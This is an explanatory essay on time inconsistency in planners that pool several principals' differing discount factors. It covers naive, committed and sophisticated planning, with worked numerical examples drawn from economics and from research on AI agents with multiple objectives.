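# Naive, sophisticated and committed planning when several people's objectives are pooled

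## Why does a planner serving several people change its mind?

A planner is time-inconsistent when the plan it judges best today will not be the plan it judges best tomorrow, even though nothing unexpected happens in between. Economists first studied the problem in individuals, such as people who keep putting off saving. It also arises when a planner acts for several people, such as a government drawing up a budget, a couple deciding how much to save, or an artificial agent working for more than one user. If those people differ in how much they care about the future, and the planner adds up their wishes afresh each day, it will keep revising its plans, although each person alone would have stuck to theirs.

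How such a planner behaves depends on how it deals with its own changes of mind. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, worked out three possibilities for a single consumer using up a fixed stock. A naive planner, whom Strotz called a "spendthrift", chooses the best plan afresh at every date and wrongly expects to follow it. A committed planner chooses one plan and carries it out, typically after removing its later options or attaching penalties to them. A sophisticated planner cannot bind itself, but it correctly predicts its later choices and picks its best response to them. Strotz's last footnote extends the problem to groups and whole economies, giving the example of a political decision to balance the budget next year instead of this year.

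### Discounting, and pooling two people who do it differently

Discounting means valuing a benefit less the later it comes. The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 by which the value is multiplied for each period of delay. Someone with a factor of 0.9 values a benefit worth 100 today at 90 if it comes one period later, 81 after two periods and 72.9 after three. With a factor of 0.5, those values are 50, 25 and 12.5.

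Discount factors vary a good deal between people. *On time-consistent equilibrium stopping under aggregation of diverse discount rates* (2023) cites a survey of estimates that differ dramatically between studies and between individuals in the same study. These differences need not come from temperament. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, point to married couples. Women tend to live longer than men and to marry men somewhat older than themselves. An estimate from Canadian data gives the wife of a 65-year-old man a remaining life about 50% longer than his, so money saved for old age is worth more to her than to him.

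Call a person or group whose objective the planner serves a principal. Take two of them, one patient with a factor of 0.9 and one impatient with a factor of 0.5, and let the planner give each a weight of one half. Suppose a plan brings both principals a benefit v at date t. Seen from today, the patient one counts it as 0.9^t × v and the impatient one as 0.5^t × v. The pooled objective, which is the weighted sum of the principals' discounted objectives, therefore counts it as D(t) × v, where

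D(t) = ½(0.9^t + 0.5^t).

D(t) is the pooled discount weight. Its first values, with the part that comes from each principal, are:

| Date t | Patient part, ½ × 0.9^t | Impatient part, ½ × 0.5^t | D(t) | Patient principal's share of D(t) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 64% |
| 2 | 0.405 | 0.125 | 0.53 | 76% |
| 3 | 0.3645 | 0.0625 | 0.427 | 85% |
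| 4 | 0.3281 | 0.0313 | 0.3593 | 91% |

The two objectives combine into a single D(t) only because both principals get the same benefit at each date. Economists call this shared consumption, as with a park or a sea wall. Under divided consumption, each principal receives a portion of the total, so the planner must also decide who gets how much and when. It can then give the impatient principal more early on and the patient one more later. The planner cannot do this with shared consumption, and two principals who value the benefit alike can disagree only about timing.

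D(t) shrinks more slowly as t grows. It is multiplied by 0.7 over the first period, then by 0.757, 0.806 and 0.841, approaching 0.9. The impatient principal gives distant dates almost no weight, so the further ahead the planner looks, the more nearly it discounts like the patient principal alone. Jackson and Yariv prove that any weighted sum of this kind is present-biased, meaning that the group is least patient about choices that are close at hand. If the members' discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the pooled weight is exactly 1/(1 + t). This is hyperbolic discounting, which psychologists and economists have used to describe impulsiveness in individuals.

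### One reversal in numbers

Suppose the planner can choose between a benefit of 1 at date 1 and a benefit of 1.4 at date 2, with either benefit shared by both principals. At date 0, it values the earlier benefit at 0.7 and the later one at 0.53 × 1.4 = 0.742, so it plans to wait. At date 1, the earlier benefit is immediate and worth its full 1, while the later one is still one period away and worth 0.7 × 1.4 = 0.98, so the planner takes the earlier benefit.

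The planner changes its mind because discounting shrinks the impatient principal's stake more than the patient principal's when both are a period away. Neither the world nor the principals' preferences change, and the patient principal wants to wait all along while the impatient one never does. At date 1, waiting is worth 1.26 to the patient principal and 0.7 to the impatient one, compared with 1 each for not waiting. The patient principal would gain 0.26 and the impatient principal would lose 0.30, so with equal weights the planner does not wait. At date 0, the gain counts as only 0.9 × 0.26 = 0.234 and the loss as 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15, so the planner prefers to wait.

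A principal's influence on the plan depends on how far in the future the planned decision is. If principal i has weight w_i and discount factor δ_i, today's planner gives it an effective weight of w_i × δ_i^t over what happens at date t. At date t, a planner that applies the pooled objective afresh gives principal i the weight w_i again, and this reset is why it changes its mind. For example, if two principals have equal weights of 0.5 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the planner at date 0 gives them effective weights of 0.45 and 0.25 over what happens at date 1, or 64% and 36% of the total. At date 1, it decides with the weights back at 50% each.

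The planner reverses its choice only when the later benefit is between about 1.32 and 1.43. If the later benefit is smaller, the planner takes the earlier one from either vantage point, and if it is larger, the planner waits from either.

Neither principal would change its mind on its own. Someone with a constant discount factor of 0.9 compares 1 at date t with 0.9 × 1.4 at date t + 1, and gets the same answer however far away t is. Strotz showed that if the weight on a future date depends on how far away that date is, only constant-rate discounting ensures that a planner never overturns its own plans. A weight attached to a calendar date, by contrast, doesn't change as the date approaches. Strotz's example was valuing champagne on a certain September day because it is his birthday. The resetting planner weighs its principals by distance from now, and D(t) is not constant-rate discounting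 even though both of its ingredients are, so the planner can overturn its own plans.

### Consistent, invariant, stationary

So far "inconsistent" has covered several distinct things. *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* (Millner and Heal, 2018) defines three properties of preferences over streams of consumption.

- *Time consistency* compares two dates. Take two plans that start with the same outcome today and differ afterwards. If the planner prefers the first plan today, then tomorrow, once the common outcome has happened, it still prefers what remains of the first.
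- *Time invariance* also compares two dates, but in another way. The planner ranks future streams in the same way at every date, counting each stream from that date.
- *Stationarity* concerns a single date. If the planner prefers one stream to another, it still prefers it when both move back by a period and the same outcome fills the gap in front.

Any two of stationarity, consistency and invariance imply the third. Suppose preferences are consistent and invariant. By consistency, today's ranking of two postponed streams matches tomorrow's ranking of the same streams when they are about to begin. By invariance, tomorrow's ranking matches today's ranking of the streams when they begin today. So postponing both streams doesn't change today's ranking of them, which is stationarity. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, had noted this in a simpler setting and ran experiments designed to distinguish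 the three properties in individuals. At least half of his subjects were time-consistent, but only three-quarters of those made stationary choices, so people can be consistent without being stationary.

The pooled planner's preferences at date 0 are not stationary. It prefers 1 now to 1.4 next period (1 against 0.98), but when both are delayed by a period, it prefers the 1.4 (0.742 against 0.7). No choice of positive weights makes the planner stationary while people's discount factors differ, because stationarity requires a single constant factor. Losing stationarity may not matter much on its own, and *Time consistency and stationarity* finds no intuitive appeal in the property at all. But any two of stationarity, time consistency and time invariance imply the third, so a planner that lacks stationarity can keep either of the other two, but not both.

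Keeping time invariance means using the same weights w_i at every date, which produces the reversal above. Millner and Heal prove that keeping time consistency requires principal i's weight at date τ to be proportional to w_i × δ_i^τ, so the planner carries forward the weights that its date-0 objective implicitly gave. With weights of 64% and 36% at date 1, waiting is worth 0.643 × 1.26 + 0.357 × 0.7 = 1.06, against 1 for not waiting, so the planner waits, as it planned at date 0. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) also shows, in a model of saving, that people with different discount factors can have a consistent collective objective if the weights may vary over time.

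*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) derives the same rule for artificial agents. Starting from axioms of rational choice, it shows that an agent pursuing several objectives with different discount factors cannot combine them with fixed weights and remain consistent. The agent has to multiply each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor at every step. Its reward must therefore depend on the past as well as its present situation, though storing one number per objective is enough. Without that memory, an agent that maximizes the same weighted sum from each new situation will reset the weights, even if nobody decided that it should.

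### Ought the weights to move?

The principals' own choices do not show whether a planner acting for them should keep time consistency or time invariance, because each principal's choices have both properties. Millner and Heal conclude that deciding between the two is a normative matter, and they illustrate the consequences with two stories, one of divided and one of shared consumption.

In the first story, identical twins of 60, Ada and Bertha, inherit a cousin's fortune, and a planner gives each of them half. Ada is impatient and Bertha patient. Ten years later a time-invariant planner returns, finds that Ada has spent much more of her half, disregards past spending, and equalizes what is left. Suppose the twins have discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9 and each spends at the pace that suits her. Under the logarithmic utility defined below, Ada then spends half of what remains each period and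 Bertha a tenth. After one period they hold 0.25 and 0.45 of the original fortune, so the planner moves 0.10 from Bertha to Ada, and takes from Bertha again at the next visit. Millner and Heal expect that most people would find this unfair to Bertha. They add that a time-consistent planner is equivalent to one that gives the twins constant weights but counts their lifetime utility from the day of the bequest, so that what Ada has already enjoyed still counts.

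Their second story is about a nation that finds oil and spends the proceeds on public goods for generations to come. The people who decide at date 10 are different from those who decided at date 0. They have their own opinions about how much the future matters, and they are unlikely to accept a smaller say because of how their predecessors weighed things. Resetting the weights therefore looks like the more plausible description of what will happen. Pitis has a related worry about consistency as an ideal, which is that it lets the preferences of the first date govern every later one. The case for carrying the weights forward is strongest when the same people are there throughout and remember what they agreed to.

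Jackson and Yariv prove that if members of a group discount at different rates, any collective utility function that respects their unanimous preferences and is time-consistent must use one member's discount factor. If no two members share a factor, the function must follow that member's preferences alone, so a rule that gives weight to two or more people is time-inconsistent. The published version, *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), keeps this result. But the theorem assumes time invariance, because its collective utility function does not depend on the date and its definition of time consistency combines stationarity with a requirement about periods in which two streams coincide. It therefore does not apply to Millner and Heal's moving weights, which give up time invariance.

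Jackson and Yariv had laboratory subjects choose streams on behalf of others who had been artificially assigned different discount factors. Three quarters of the subjects were present-biased, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent by the study's definition. But subjects made each choice only once and did not choose again a period later, so, as Millner and Heal object, the experiment is strong evidence against stationarity but little evidence about reversals. Millner and Heal also cite a study of household spending that rejects a single common discount factor with fixed weights but finds considerable support for weights that evolve as consistency requires. Real couples may therefore reset the weights less than the simple formula suggests, whereas a planner that applies the same pooled objective anew at each date resets them completely.

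### A stock to use up

The planner chooses between 1 and 1.4 only once, but a resource that runs down raises the same issue at every date. Strotz used such a resource in his own analysis, and mentions a man rationing fresh water on an ocean voyage. Suppose the planner holds one unit of a shared resource at date 0, and the stock neither grows nor spoils. At each date t = 0, 1, 2, …, the planner draws an amount c_t, which both principals enjoy in full. The draws cannot total more than 1.

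Each principal gets a utility of ln c_t, the natural logarithm of the amount drawn. Logarithmic utility means that a given percentage increase in consumption is worth the same whether there is much or little of it, so that going from 0.01 to 0.02 adds as much as going from 0.1 to 0.2. The values come out negative, because the logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, but only the differences between plans matter. The planner's pooled objective at date 0 is then

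D(0) ln c_0 + D(1) ln c_1 + D(2) ln c_2 + …

The patient principal's discount factors sum to 10 over all dates and the impatient principal's to 2, so the weights D(t) sum to 6. A planner that resets its weights at any later date faces the same problem, but with the remaining stock instead of one unit. Under logarithmic utility, it wants to divide that stock in the same proportions, however much is left.

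On their own, the patient principal would use a tenth of the remaining stock at each date and the impatient principal would use half. The planner disagrees with its own earlier plans by less than the principals disagree with each other, but the disagreement never ends. If the planner could fix every draw at date 0, it would make them proportional to D(t), leaving about 0.76 units for date 2 for every unit it used at date 1. At date 1, it would prefer to leave 0.70.

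## What would the planner do if it could fix its plan once?

Suppose the planner in the stock example can fix every draw at date 0 and must then keep to the list. Under logarithmic utility, a small addition to the draw at date t raises the pooled objective by D(t)/c_t per unit added. If this figure were higher at one date than at another, the planner could gain by moving a little consumption to the date with the higher figure. In the best plan it is therefore equal at all dates, which is why the draws are proportional to D(t). Since the weights D(t) sum to 6,

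c_t = D(t)/6 = (0.9^t + 0.5^t)/12.

An extra unit of consumption is then worth 1/0.1667 = 6 at date 0 and 0.7/0.1167 = 6 at date 1, so the planner gains nothing by shifting consumption between the two dates.

| Date | Stock before the draw | Draw | Draw as a share of the stock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.167 | 16.7% |
| 1 | 0.833 | 0.117 | 14.0% |
| 2 | 0.717 | 0.088 | 12.3% |
| 3 | 0.628 | 0.071 | 11.3% |
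| 4 | 0.557 | 0.060 | 10.7% |
| 10 | 0.291 | 0.029 | 10.0% |

After ten draws, 29% of the stock remains. The patient principal alone would have left 35% by then, and the impatient one 0.1%.

### Who counts when

The formula has one term for each principal, 0.9^t/12 for the patient one and 0.5^t/12 for the impatient one. The terms are equal at date 0, but the impatient principal's term shrinks faster, with 94% of its total falling in the first four dates, against 34% for the patient principal's. The impatient principal therefore raises the early draws and has almost no effect on the late ones. In the long run the planner draws a tenth of the remaining stock at each date, as the patient principal would alone.

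Under divided consumption, the two terms are literally what each principal receives. Millner and Heal (2014), in *Resolving Intertemporal Conflicts*, solved the problem of a group that commits at the outset to an efficient plan for a common asset. With logarithmic utility, each member's consumption is proportional to the member's weight times the member's own discount weight for that date. Applied to the example, this gives the patient principal 0.9^t/12 and the impatient one 0.5^t/12, so the total draws are the same as under shared consumption. (The match is special to logarithmic utility.)

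Equal weights therefore give the patient principal five-sixths of the stock overall, and never less than the impatient one at any date. Millner and Heal note that impatient members would do better by claiming to be patient. They find only one set of weights under which nobody can gain by misstating a discount rate, whatever the others announce, and it favours the impatient. In the example, those weights are one-sixth for the patient principal and five-sixths for the impatient one. Each then gets half of the stock and spends it at their preferred pace.

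Choosing the weights is a separate decision from committing to a plan, and each set of weights gives a different committed plan. This section uses equal weights for simplicity, but commitment does not require them.

### What the planner has to remember

The planner draws a smaller share of the stock at each successive date, so a rule based only on the remaining stock cannot reproduce its plan. Suppose two planners serve the same two principals. One starts at date 0 with 0.833 units, and the other started with one unit and has 0.833 left at date 1. The first draws a sixth of its stock, or 0.139, and the second draws 14%, or 0.117.

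If the stock always started at one unit and could only fall, the planner could infer the date from the amount left and follow the plan using a list of draws for each stock level. This fails if the starting stock can vary or the stock can be refilled. If an unforeseen delivery brought the stock back to one unit just before the draw at date 3, a planner still following its date-0 objective would draw 0.113. A planner using a rule based on the stock alone would start the plan over and draw 0.167.

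One solution is to remember the starting date. Another is to carry the weights forward, as time consistency requires, and treat them as part of the planner's state, meaning the information on which it bases its next decision. With two principals, a single number is enough. Let p be the patient principal's weight and 1 − p the impatient one's. As their discount factors sum to 10 and 2, the planner draws the share

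1/(10p + 2(1 − p))

of the stock, and then updates the weight to

0.9p/(0.9p + 0.5(1 − p)).

Starting from p = 0.5, this gives shares of 16.7%, 14.0%, 12.3% and so on, as in the table. The planner no longer needs the date or the original size of the stock.

Remembering the date works here only because the discount factors are constant. In Pitis's more general setting, an objective's discount factor may depend on the situation and on the action taken. Two histories of equal length can then lead to different weights, so the agent has to track the weights themselves. Storing the whole history would also work, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length.

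### Decision problems with several discount factors

The same need for memory appears in Markov decision processes, the standard model of step-by-step decisions in operations research and machine learning. At each date the agent picks an action, which together with the current state determines its reward and the probabilities of the next state. If there are finitely many states and actions and the agent discounts all rewards by one constant factor, some stationary policy is always optimal. A stationary policy prescribes the same action every time the agent is in a given state.

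This fails when the agent adds up rewards that it discounts at different rates. Pitis gives an example with the same two discount factors and a single state, in which the agent either works or plays at every date. Playing is worth 0.5 to the objective with a factor of 0.5, and working is worth 0.3 to the objective with a factor of 0.9. If we add the two objectives' values at date 0, playing forever is worth 1.00, working forever is worth 3.00, playing once and then working forever is worth 3.20, and playing twice and then working forever is worth 3.18.

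The best plan is to play once. A stationary policy cannot carry it out, because the state is the same at every date. Randomizing does not help either, because an agent that plays with probability q at each date gets 3 − 2q on average, which is at most 3.00.

Eugene Feinberg and Adam Shwartz worked out the general theory in *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria*. For sums of this kind, there may be no near-optimal stationary policy, even with finitely many states and actions and with randomizing allowed. But there is always an optimal policy that depends only on the current state and the date, and in finite problems one such policy becomes stationary from some date onward.

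The agent needs to add only the date to the state. Feinberg and Shwartz explain in *Mixed Criteria* that treating the state and date together as a new, larger state turns the problem into an ordinary one with a single discount factor. Carmon (2007), in *Markov Decision Processes with General Discount Functions*, writes out the conversion, which applies the largest discount factor to every reward and shrinks the rewards that had smaller factors over time to compensate. In the example, the agent discounts everything by 0.9. The reward for working stays at 0.3, while the reward for playing is multiplied by 0.5/0.9 at every date, giving 0.5, 0.278, 0.154 and so on, so playing is better at date 0 and working is better from date 1 on.

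The date at which the policy settles down has a computable upper limit. The policy must have settled once the most that the other objectives could still have at stake falls below the smallest loss a single wrong action can cause the most patient objective, measured in the same terms. In the example, that smallest loss is 0.3, from playing once instead of working. The impatient objective has at most 1.00 at stake at date 0, then 0.556, 0.309 and 0.171 at the next three dates. The amount is below 0.3 from date 3, so no optimal policy can include playing from then on. The agent can work out the earlier dates backwards from there, and finds that it should play at date 0 and work at dates 1 and 2. If several actions are equally good for the most patient objective, the next most patient one breaks the tie, and so on.

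The stock example does not settle down in this way. The planner can vary its draw by any amount, so its mistakes can be arbitrarily small. Carmon notes that this is why the result needs finitely many states and actions. The share drawn falls towards 10% but never reaches it, so the committed planner has to keep track of the date or the weights forever.

An infinite number of principals can also cause problems. Carmon and Shwartz (2008), in *Eventually-stationary policies for Markov decision models with non-constant discounting*, extend the result to certain infinite sums of discount factors with a largest factor below 1. Hyperbolic discounting, which arises when the principals' factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, falls outside this class because there is no most patient principal and so no largest factor.

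### Why the committed plan is the yardstick

The committed planner chooses the stream of draws that is best by the date-0 pooled objective. A planner that replans at every date, or one that plans around its own revisions, draws from the same stock, so the committed planner could have chosen whatever stream either of them ends up with. Neither can therefore score higher by that objective, and the difference between its score and the committed planner's is the loss from lack of commitment.

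The plan is also efficient. Both principals have positive weights, so any change that helped one without hurting the other would raise the pooled objective, and the planner would already have made it. Heal and Millner (2013) use this property in *Discounting under Disagreement* to argue that the principals would not agree to reopen the plan.

These comparisons all take the viewpoint of date 0. In the table, the planner reaches date 3 with 0.628 units and draws 0.071. If the same principals had first appointed it at date 3 with the same 0.628 units, it would have drawn 0.105, solely because planning began later.

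Economists who study government policy have argued over this for decades. Their problem has a different source. A government may want to promise low inflation so that people expect it, and later have no reason to keep the promise. Still, the standard solution is the plan that looks best from the first date, and it raises the same question, which the economist Lars Svensson put in 1999 as "What is special about date zero?" Brendon and Ellison (2017), in *Time-Consistently Undominated Policies*, collect three complaints about such plans:

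- Policy depends on how much time has passed since the plan was made, even if nothing else has changed.
- A plan that is best at the first date can look terrible later on. In some models of social insurance, it drives the consumption of almost everyone towards zero, although the policymaker cares about everyone equally.
- When better information shows that the plan rested on a mistaken model, there is no obvious way to update it without breaking the original commitment.

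The complaint about later outcomes applies to divided consumption. By date 10 the impatient principal receives 0.00008 units and the patient one 0.029, under a plan that gave them equal weights. Heal and Millner prove that when a group commits to an efficient plan for a renewable resource, and the resource settles at a steady level, the most patient member ends up with all of the consumption. They acknowledge that it is hard to say why the preferences at the first date should decide the outcome, but add that letting the group revise its plan freely would reward impatience, as it did in the story of Ada and Bertha.

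### Giving the first date less power

One proposal from monetary economics, which Michael Woodford called the timeless perspective, is to follow from the start the rule that the first-date plan eventually leads to. In the stock example, the planner would draw a tenth of the stock at every date. This removes the special treatment of date 0, but only by adopting the patient principal's plan, so the impatient principal has no say at any date. Brendon and Ellison show that, in the policy problems they study, another available policy can be better than the timeless rule from the viewpoint of every date.

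One proposal is to look for policies that remain acceptable at every date instead of being best at one. It rules out a policy if another would be better at all dates, or if the policy is worse than an alternative within a set of choices where no inconsistency arises. The remaining policies still give weight to old promises, but that weight declines at roughly the policymaker's discount rate.

Pitis arrives at something similar for artificial agents, which he calls historical discounting. At each step, the agent mixes the weights it has carried forward with the original ones. If it puts 90% on the carried weights in the stock example, the impatient principal's weight settles at about 10.5% instead of vanishing. (This assumes that the agent rescales the weights to sum to 1 at each step, which is one of several options that Pitis leaves open.)

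He also tests how much value the first date loses from this, using a version of the work-and-play example in which the agent's taste for play gradually changes, over the first ten dates, into a lasting taste for playing only now and then. A fully committed agent plays once and works forever, which is worth 3.200 by the first date's standards but ignores the new taste. An agent that puts 90% on the carried weights plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every tenth step, which is worth 3.105. With no weight on the past, the value is 2.635, so the compromise loses less than a fifth of the gain from full commitment. The loss is small because the two plans differ only in the distant future, to which the first date's planner gives little weight.

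## What happens if the planner replans at every step?

A naive planner solves the same problem as the committed planner, but solves it again at every date. The procedure has four steps:

1. Find the best plan from now on, using the pooled objective with its original weights.
2. Carry out the first action of that plan.
3. Discard the rest.
4. At the next date, go back to step 1 with whatever is left.

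At each step, the planner expects to carry out its whole plan, but it takes only the first action before making a new plan. Its behaviour therefore need not match any of the plans it made. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (Hu and Zhou, 2024) shows this for decisions about when to stop an activity.

In the stock example, the committed and naive planners both draw a sixth of the stock at date 0. At date 1 the naive planner resets the weights and again draws a sixth of what remains, so unlike the committed planner, it does not need to keep track of the date.

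| Date | Stock before the draw | Naive draw | Draw it had planned one date earlier | Committed draw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.167 | – | 0.167 |
| 1 | 0.833 | 0.139 | 0.117 | 0.117 |
| 2 | 0.694 | 0.116 | 0.097 | 0.088 |
| 3 | 0.579 | 0.096 | 0.081 | 0.071 |
| 4 | 0.482 | 0.080 | 0.068 | 0.060 |
| 10 | 0.162 | 0.027 | 0.023 | 0.029 |

At every date the planner draws 16.7% of the remaining stock and intends to draw only 14% at the next. When the next date comes, it replans and draws 16.7% again, 19% more than it had intended. After ten draws, 16% of the original stock is left, compared with 29% under the committed plan. From date 9 on, the naive planner draws less than the committed one because it has so little stock left.

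The planner's inconsistency shows only when its draws are compared with its forecasts. A single person with a constant discount factor of 5/6, or about 0.83, would also use a sixth of the stock at every date, but would have planned to do so. A naive planner does not always use the stock quickly. Strotz concedes in a footnote that an inconsistent person may spend more cautiously than a consistent one who is less patient. Here, the impatient principal alone would use half the stock at each date instead of a sixth.

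The amount of stock left also depends on how often the planner reconsiders. Strotz drew the path of a consumer who follows each plan until the next review and then makes a new one. In the stock example, a planner that reviews its plan every five dates has 25% of the stock left after ten draws, while one that reviews every two dates has 19% left. With reviews every five dates, the draws fall to 0.060 at date 4 and jump to 0.083 at date 5, when the weights go back to one half each.

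### Planners that never notice, and committees that take turns

Strotz's spendthrift is someone who, through lack of training or insight, never recognises this pattern. He thought this explained why people so often plan to cut back later, resolving to save from next month or to quit smoking after the weekend. Sellers profit from it by offering goods with no down payment and nothing due for two months. His evidence was everyday observations like these, which illustrate the behaviour but don't show how common it is. He added that if the weight on future benefits rose with distance, the same mistake would produce a miser, who saves for a purchase and keeps postponing it. A spendthrift who expects to keep the current plan sees no reason to pay for a device that would enforce it.

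The planner can be a different person at each date. Strotz imagines a family of brothers whose eldest, as head, decides how to share the yearly income of an estate. Each brother cares about all of them but weights their interests in his own way. Every year the eldest dies and the next takes over. The head might set up an irrevocable trust, or favour the brothers he prefers while he is in charge. A naive head does neither, because he expects his successors to follow his plan.

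Committees can produce the same pattern. *Time consistent portfolio management* (2010) explains that in an investment team whose members discount at different rates, the weights represent each member's power within the group. If that power is the same at every meeting, the weights reset at each one. Suppose a new committee takes over the stock at every date and gives the same two principals equal weight. Each committee draws a sixth of the stock and publishes a schedule of smaller draws for its successors, who ignore it. Each follows its own objective, and its schedule is wrong only in predicting what its successors will draw.

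Governments may well know that their successors will replan. Ekeland and Lazrak (2008), in *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent*, study a series of governments that each maximize the discounted lifetime utilities of everyone alive or yet to be born. Each government leaves out the dead, so the objective resets as generations pass. Under certain restrictions, the government's discount weights are a mixture of two constant-rate ones, like D(t). The model assumes that each government foresees what later governments will do. A government that expected its successors to follow its long-term budget would instead behave like the naive planner.

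### How much can naive planning cost?

In the stock example, the naive planner uses too much too early but does nothing drastic. Its losses can be far larger when it has to finish a task and can put it off. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) represents a task as a network of points joined by one-way links, each with a cost. An agent has to get from a start to a goal. At each point, it multiplies the cost of the next link by a factor b, which is greater than 1, and finds the route to the goal with the lowest total. It takes one link, then repeats the calculation.

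In their opening example b is 2, so the agent counts the next link in full and all later links at half their cost. There are three routes:

| Route | Cost of each link | True total | As seen from the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 16, 2, 2 | 20 | 18 |
| B | 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 16 |
| C | 8, 2, 16 | 26 | 17 |

Routes B and C share their first link. The agent starts on B, but after one link it evaluates the rest of B at 12 and the rest of C at 10. It switches to C, and its total is 26 when it could have been 20.

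The worst cases build on a story by the economist George Akerlof, who had a parcel to send and every day resolved to send it the next day. Kleinberg and Oren let the agent either finish at once for a cost of 1 or wait. Waiting costs nothing, but each wait multiplies the cost of finishing by some number below b. With b equal to 2 and a multiplier of 1.9, finishing tomorrow always looks like 0.95 times the cost of finishing now, so each day the agent waits, planning to finish the next day. After ten delays, finishing costs 613 times as much as it did at the start. The ratio of the agent's total cost to the lowest possible cost therefore grows exponentially with the number of points in the network.

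Kleinberg and Oren also prove a partial converse. If the ratio is exponential in the size of a large network, the network must contain a large copy of the parcel problem, which is a long chain of points, each with its own way of reaching the goal. The ratio therefore cannot be exponential when the agent has few chances to postpone.

### What carries over to pooled discounting

Unlike a pooled objective, this model exaggerates only the cost of the next step and counts all later costs equally. *The Price of Uncertainty in Present-Biased Planning* (2017) adopts the same simplification and also assumes naive agents. Under pooled discounting, the planner becomes patient gradually instead of all at once after the first period. *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience* (2016) extends Jackson and Yariv's result on present bias, proving that a weighted average of discount functions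 always shows more of this growing patience than the member who has least of it.

On the three routes, the pooled planner behaves much like the present-biased agent. Suppose the principals share all the costs. At the start, routes A, B and C cost 18.46, 17.84 and 17.88, so the planner sets out on B. One link later, finishing B costs 8 + 0.7 × 8 = 13.6 and finishing C costs 2 + 0.7 × 16 = 13.2, so it switches to C. By the date-0 pooled objective, the switch raises the cost only from 17.84 to 17.88, and both routes still beat A, which Kleinberg and Oren count as optimal. Their ratio compares undiscounted totals, here 26 against 20. A planner whose principals really do discount the future has no reason to minimize those totals, so the ratio is a poor measure of its loss.

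The exponential result still holds when costs are measured by the date-0 pooled objective. Take a repair that both principals must pay for by date 10, which costs 1 now and 1.4 times as much after each period of delay. At date 0, paying at once costs 1, paying at date 1 costs 0.7 × 1.4 = 0.98, and paying at date 2 costs 0.53 × 1.96 = 1.04. The planner decides to pay at date 1. At date 1 it makes the same comparison and decides to wait one more period, and it keeps delaying in this way until the deadline. It pays 28.9 at date 10, which costs 5.06 from the date-0 perspective, about five times the cost of its original plan. If the deadline were date 20, the ratio would be 52.

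This happens for any cost that grows by a factor between 1.11 and 1.43 per period. Below 1.11 even the patient principal would rather wait, and above 1.43 the planner pays immediately. More generally, the lower limit is one divided by the largest discount factor, and the upper limit is one divided by the weighted average discount factor. The limits differ whenever the principals discount differently. For Kleinberg and Oren's agent with b equal to 2, the range is 1 to 2, so pooling these two principals creates a milder version of the problem.

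(The impatient principal would not call it a problem at all. With a factor of 0.5, it prefers to delay the repair for as long as possible, and the naive planner lets it.)

Kleinberg and Oren's agents also abandon projects halfway. With b equal to 2, an agent that has to pay 1 and then 4 to earn a reward of 7 will pay the 1 and then give up, because the 4 counts for more once it is due. A pooled planner can do this too, but only if the first payment is small. Suppose a project costs 0.1 at date 0 and 4 at date 1, and brings both principals a benefit of 5.6 at date 2. At date 0 the planner values the costs at 2.9 and the benefit at 2.97, so it begins. At date 1 it compares a cost of 4 with a benefit of 3.92 and stops. If the second payment is 4, the pooled planner can waste at most about 0.23 on the first, compared with almost 2 for the agent with b equal to 2.

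The theorem about the shape of bad networks does not carry over directly. Its proof requires that one step of the agent's route multiply the remaining cost by at most b. Under pooled discounting, a planner may accept a far larger cost if it is far enough away, so no such fixed limit applies to undiscounted costs. The worst case also depends on the bias staying the same. *Present-Biased Optimization* (2020) describes later work in which the bias is drawn at random, and the worst-case ratio is exponential for some distributions and constant for others.

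### Planners that are partly right

A planner may know that it will change its mind and still underestimate by how much. The economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin called this partial naivety. Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, add it to the network model by giving the agent two numbers, its true bias b and the bias b′ that it believes it has. A fully naive agent believes that b′ is 1. According to a review of the evidence that they cite, most people are partially naive and underestimate their bias, so b′ is below b.

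An agent that underestimates its bias even slightly can, in the worst case, do exponentially badly, like a naive one. If its true bias b is 2 and it believes its bias is 1.9, it will wait forever when the price grows by a factor of 1.95 at each step. It delays because 1.95 is below its true bias, and it expects to finish next time because 1.95 is above its believed bias. An agent that knows its bias exactly never pays more than b times the minimum, and one that overestimates its bias never pays more than b′ times the minimum, where b′ is its believed bias.

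The pooled planner makes the equivalent mistake about weights. A fully naive planner expects the patient principal to have 64% of the weight at the next date, but it will actually be 50%. In the repair example, the planner expects the next planner to pay promptly as long as it thinks this weight will be above 53.6%. A planner that believed 55% would have corrected most of the error but would still put off the repair until date 10.

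### Would it learn?

The naive planner breaks its latest plan at every date, so it gets plenty of evidence that it doesn't stick to its plans. Strotz thought that people who keep abandoning their plans may learn to distrust themselves. He supposed that most people are taught as children to discount at a constant rate, though some never learn.

Hu and Zhou model an agent that learns by facing the same problem repeatedly. In each round, it assumes that it will act later as it did in the previous round, and chooses its best response at every date. In a problem with T periods, it becomes sophisticated after at most T − 1 rounds. All agents act the same way at the final date, because they have no choice left, and each round corrects the agent's behaviour on at least one more date, working backwards from there.

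For the repair with its deadline at date 10, the procedure takes nine rounds. The planner first pays at date 10. Having seen this, it pays at date 0. It then expects to pay promptly whenever the repair comes up, so it thinks waiting is safe and pays at date 8. The payment date then moves to 0, 6, 0, 4, 0, 2 and finally 0, where it stays. Learning can therefore make the planner's behaviour worse for a time before making it better.

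The procedure also requires knowledge that a real planner may lack. Hu and Zhou's agent knows what it would have done at every date, including dates it never reached. A real planner that pays at date 0 gets no evidence about what it would have done at date 1. It might go on believing that it would have delayed until date 10, and so keep paying at date 0. Many problems also occur only once. A planner using up a single stock cannot run it down, learn and start over. It could still compare each draw with the one it had planned if it kept a copy of the plan, but step 3 of the naive procedure discards that copy.

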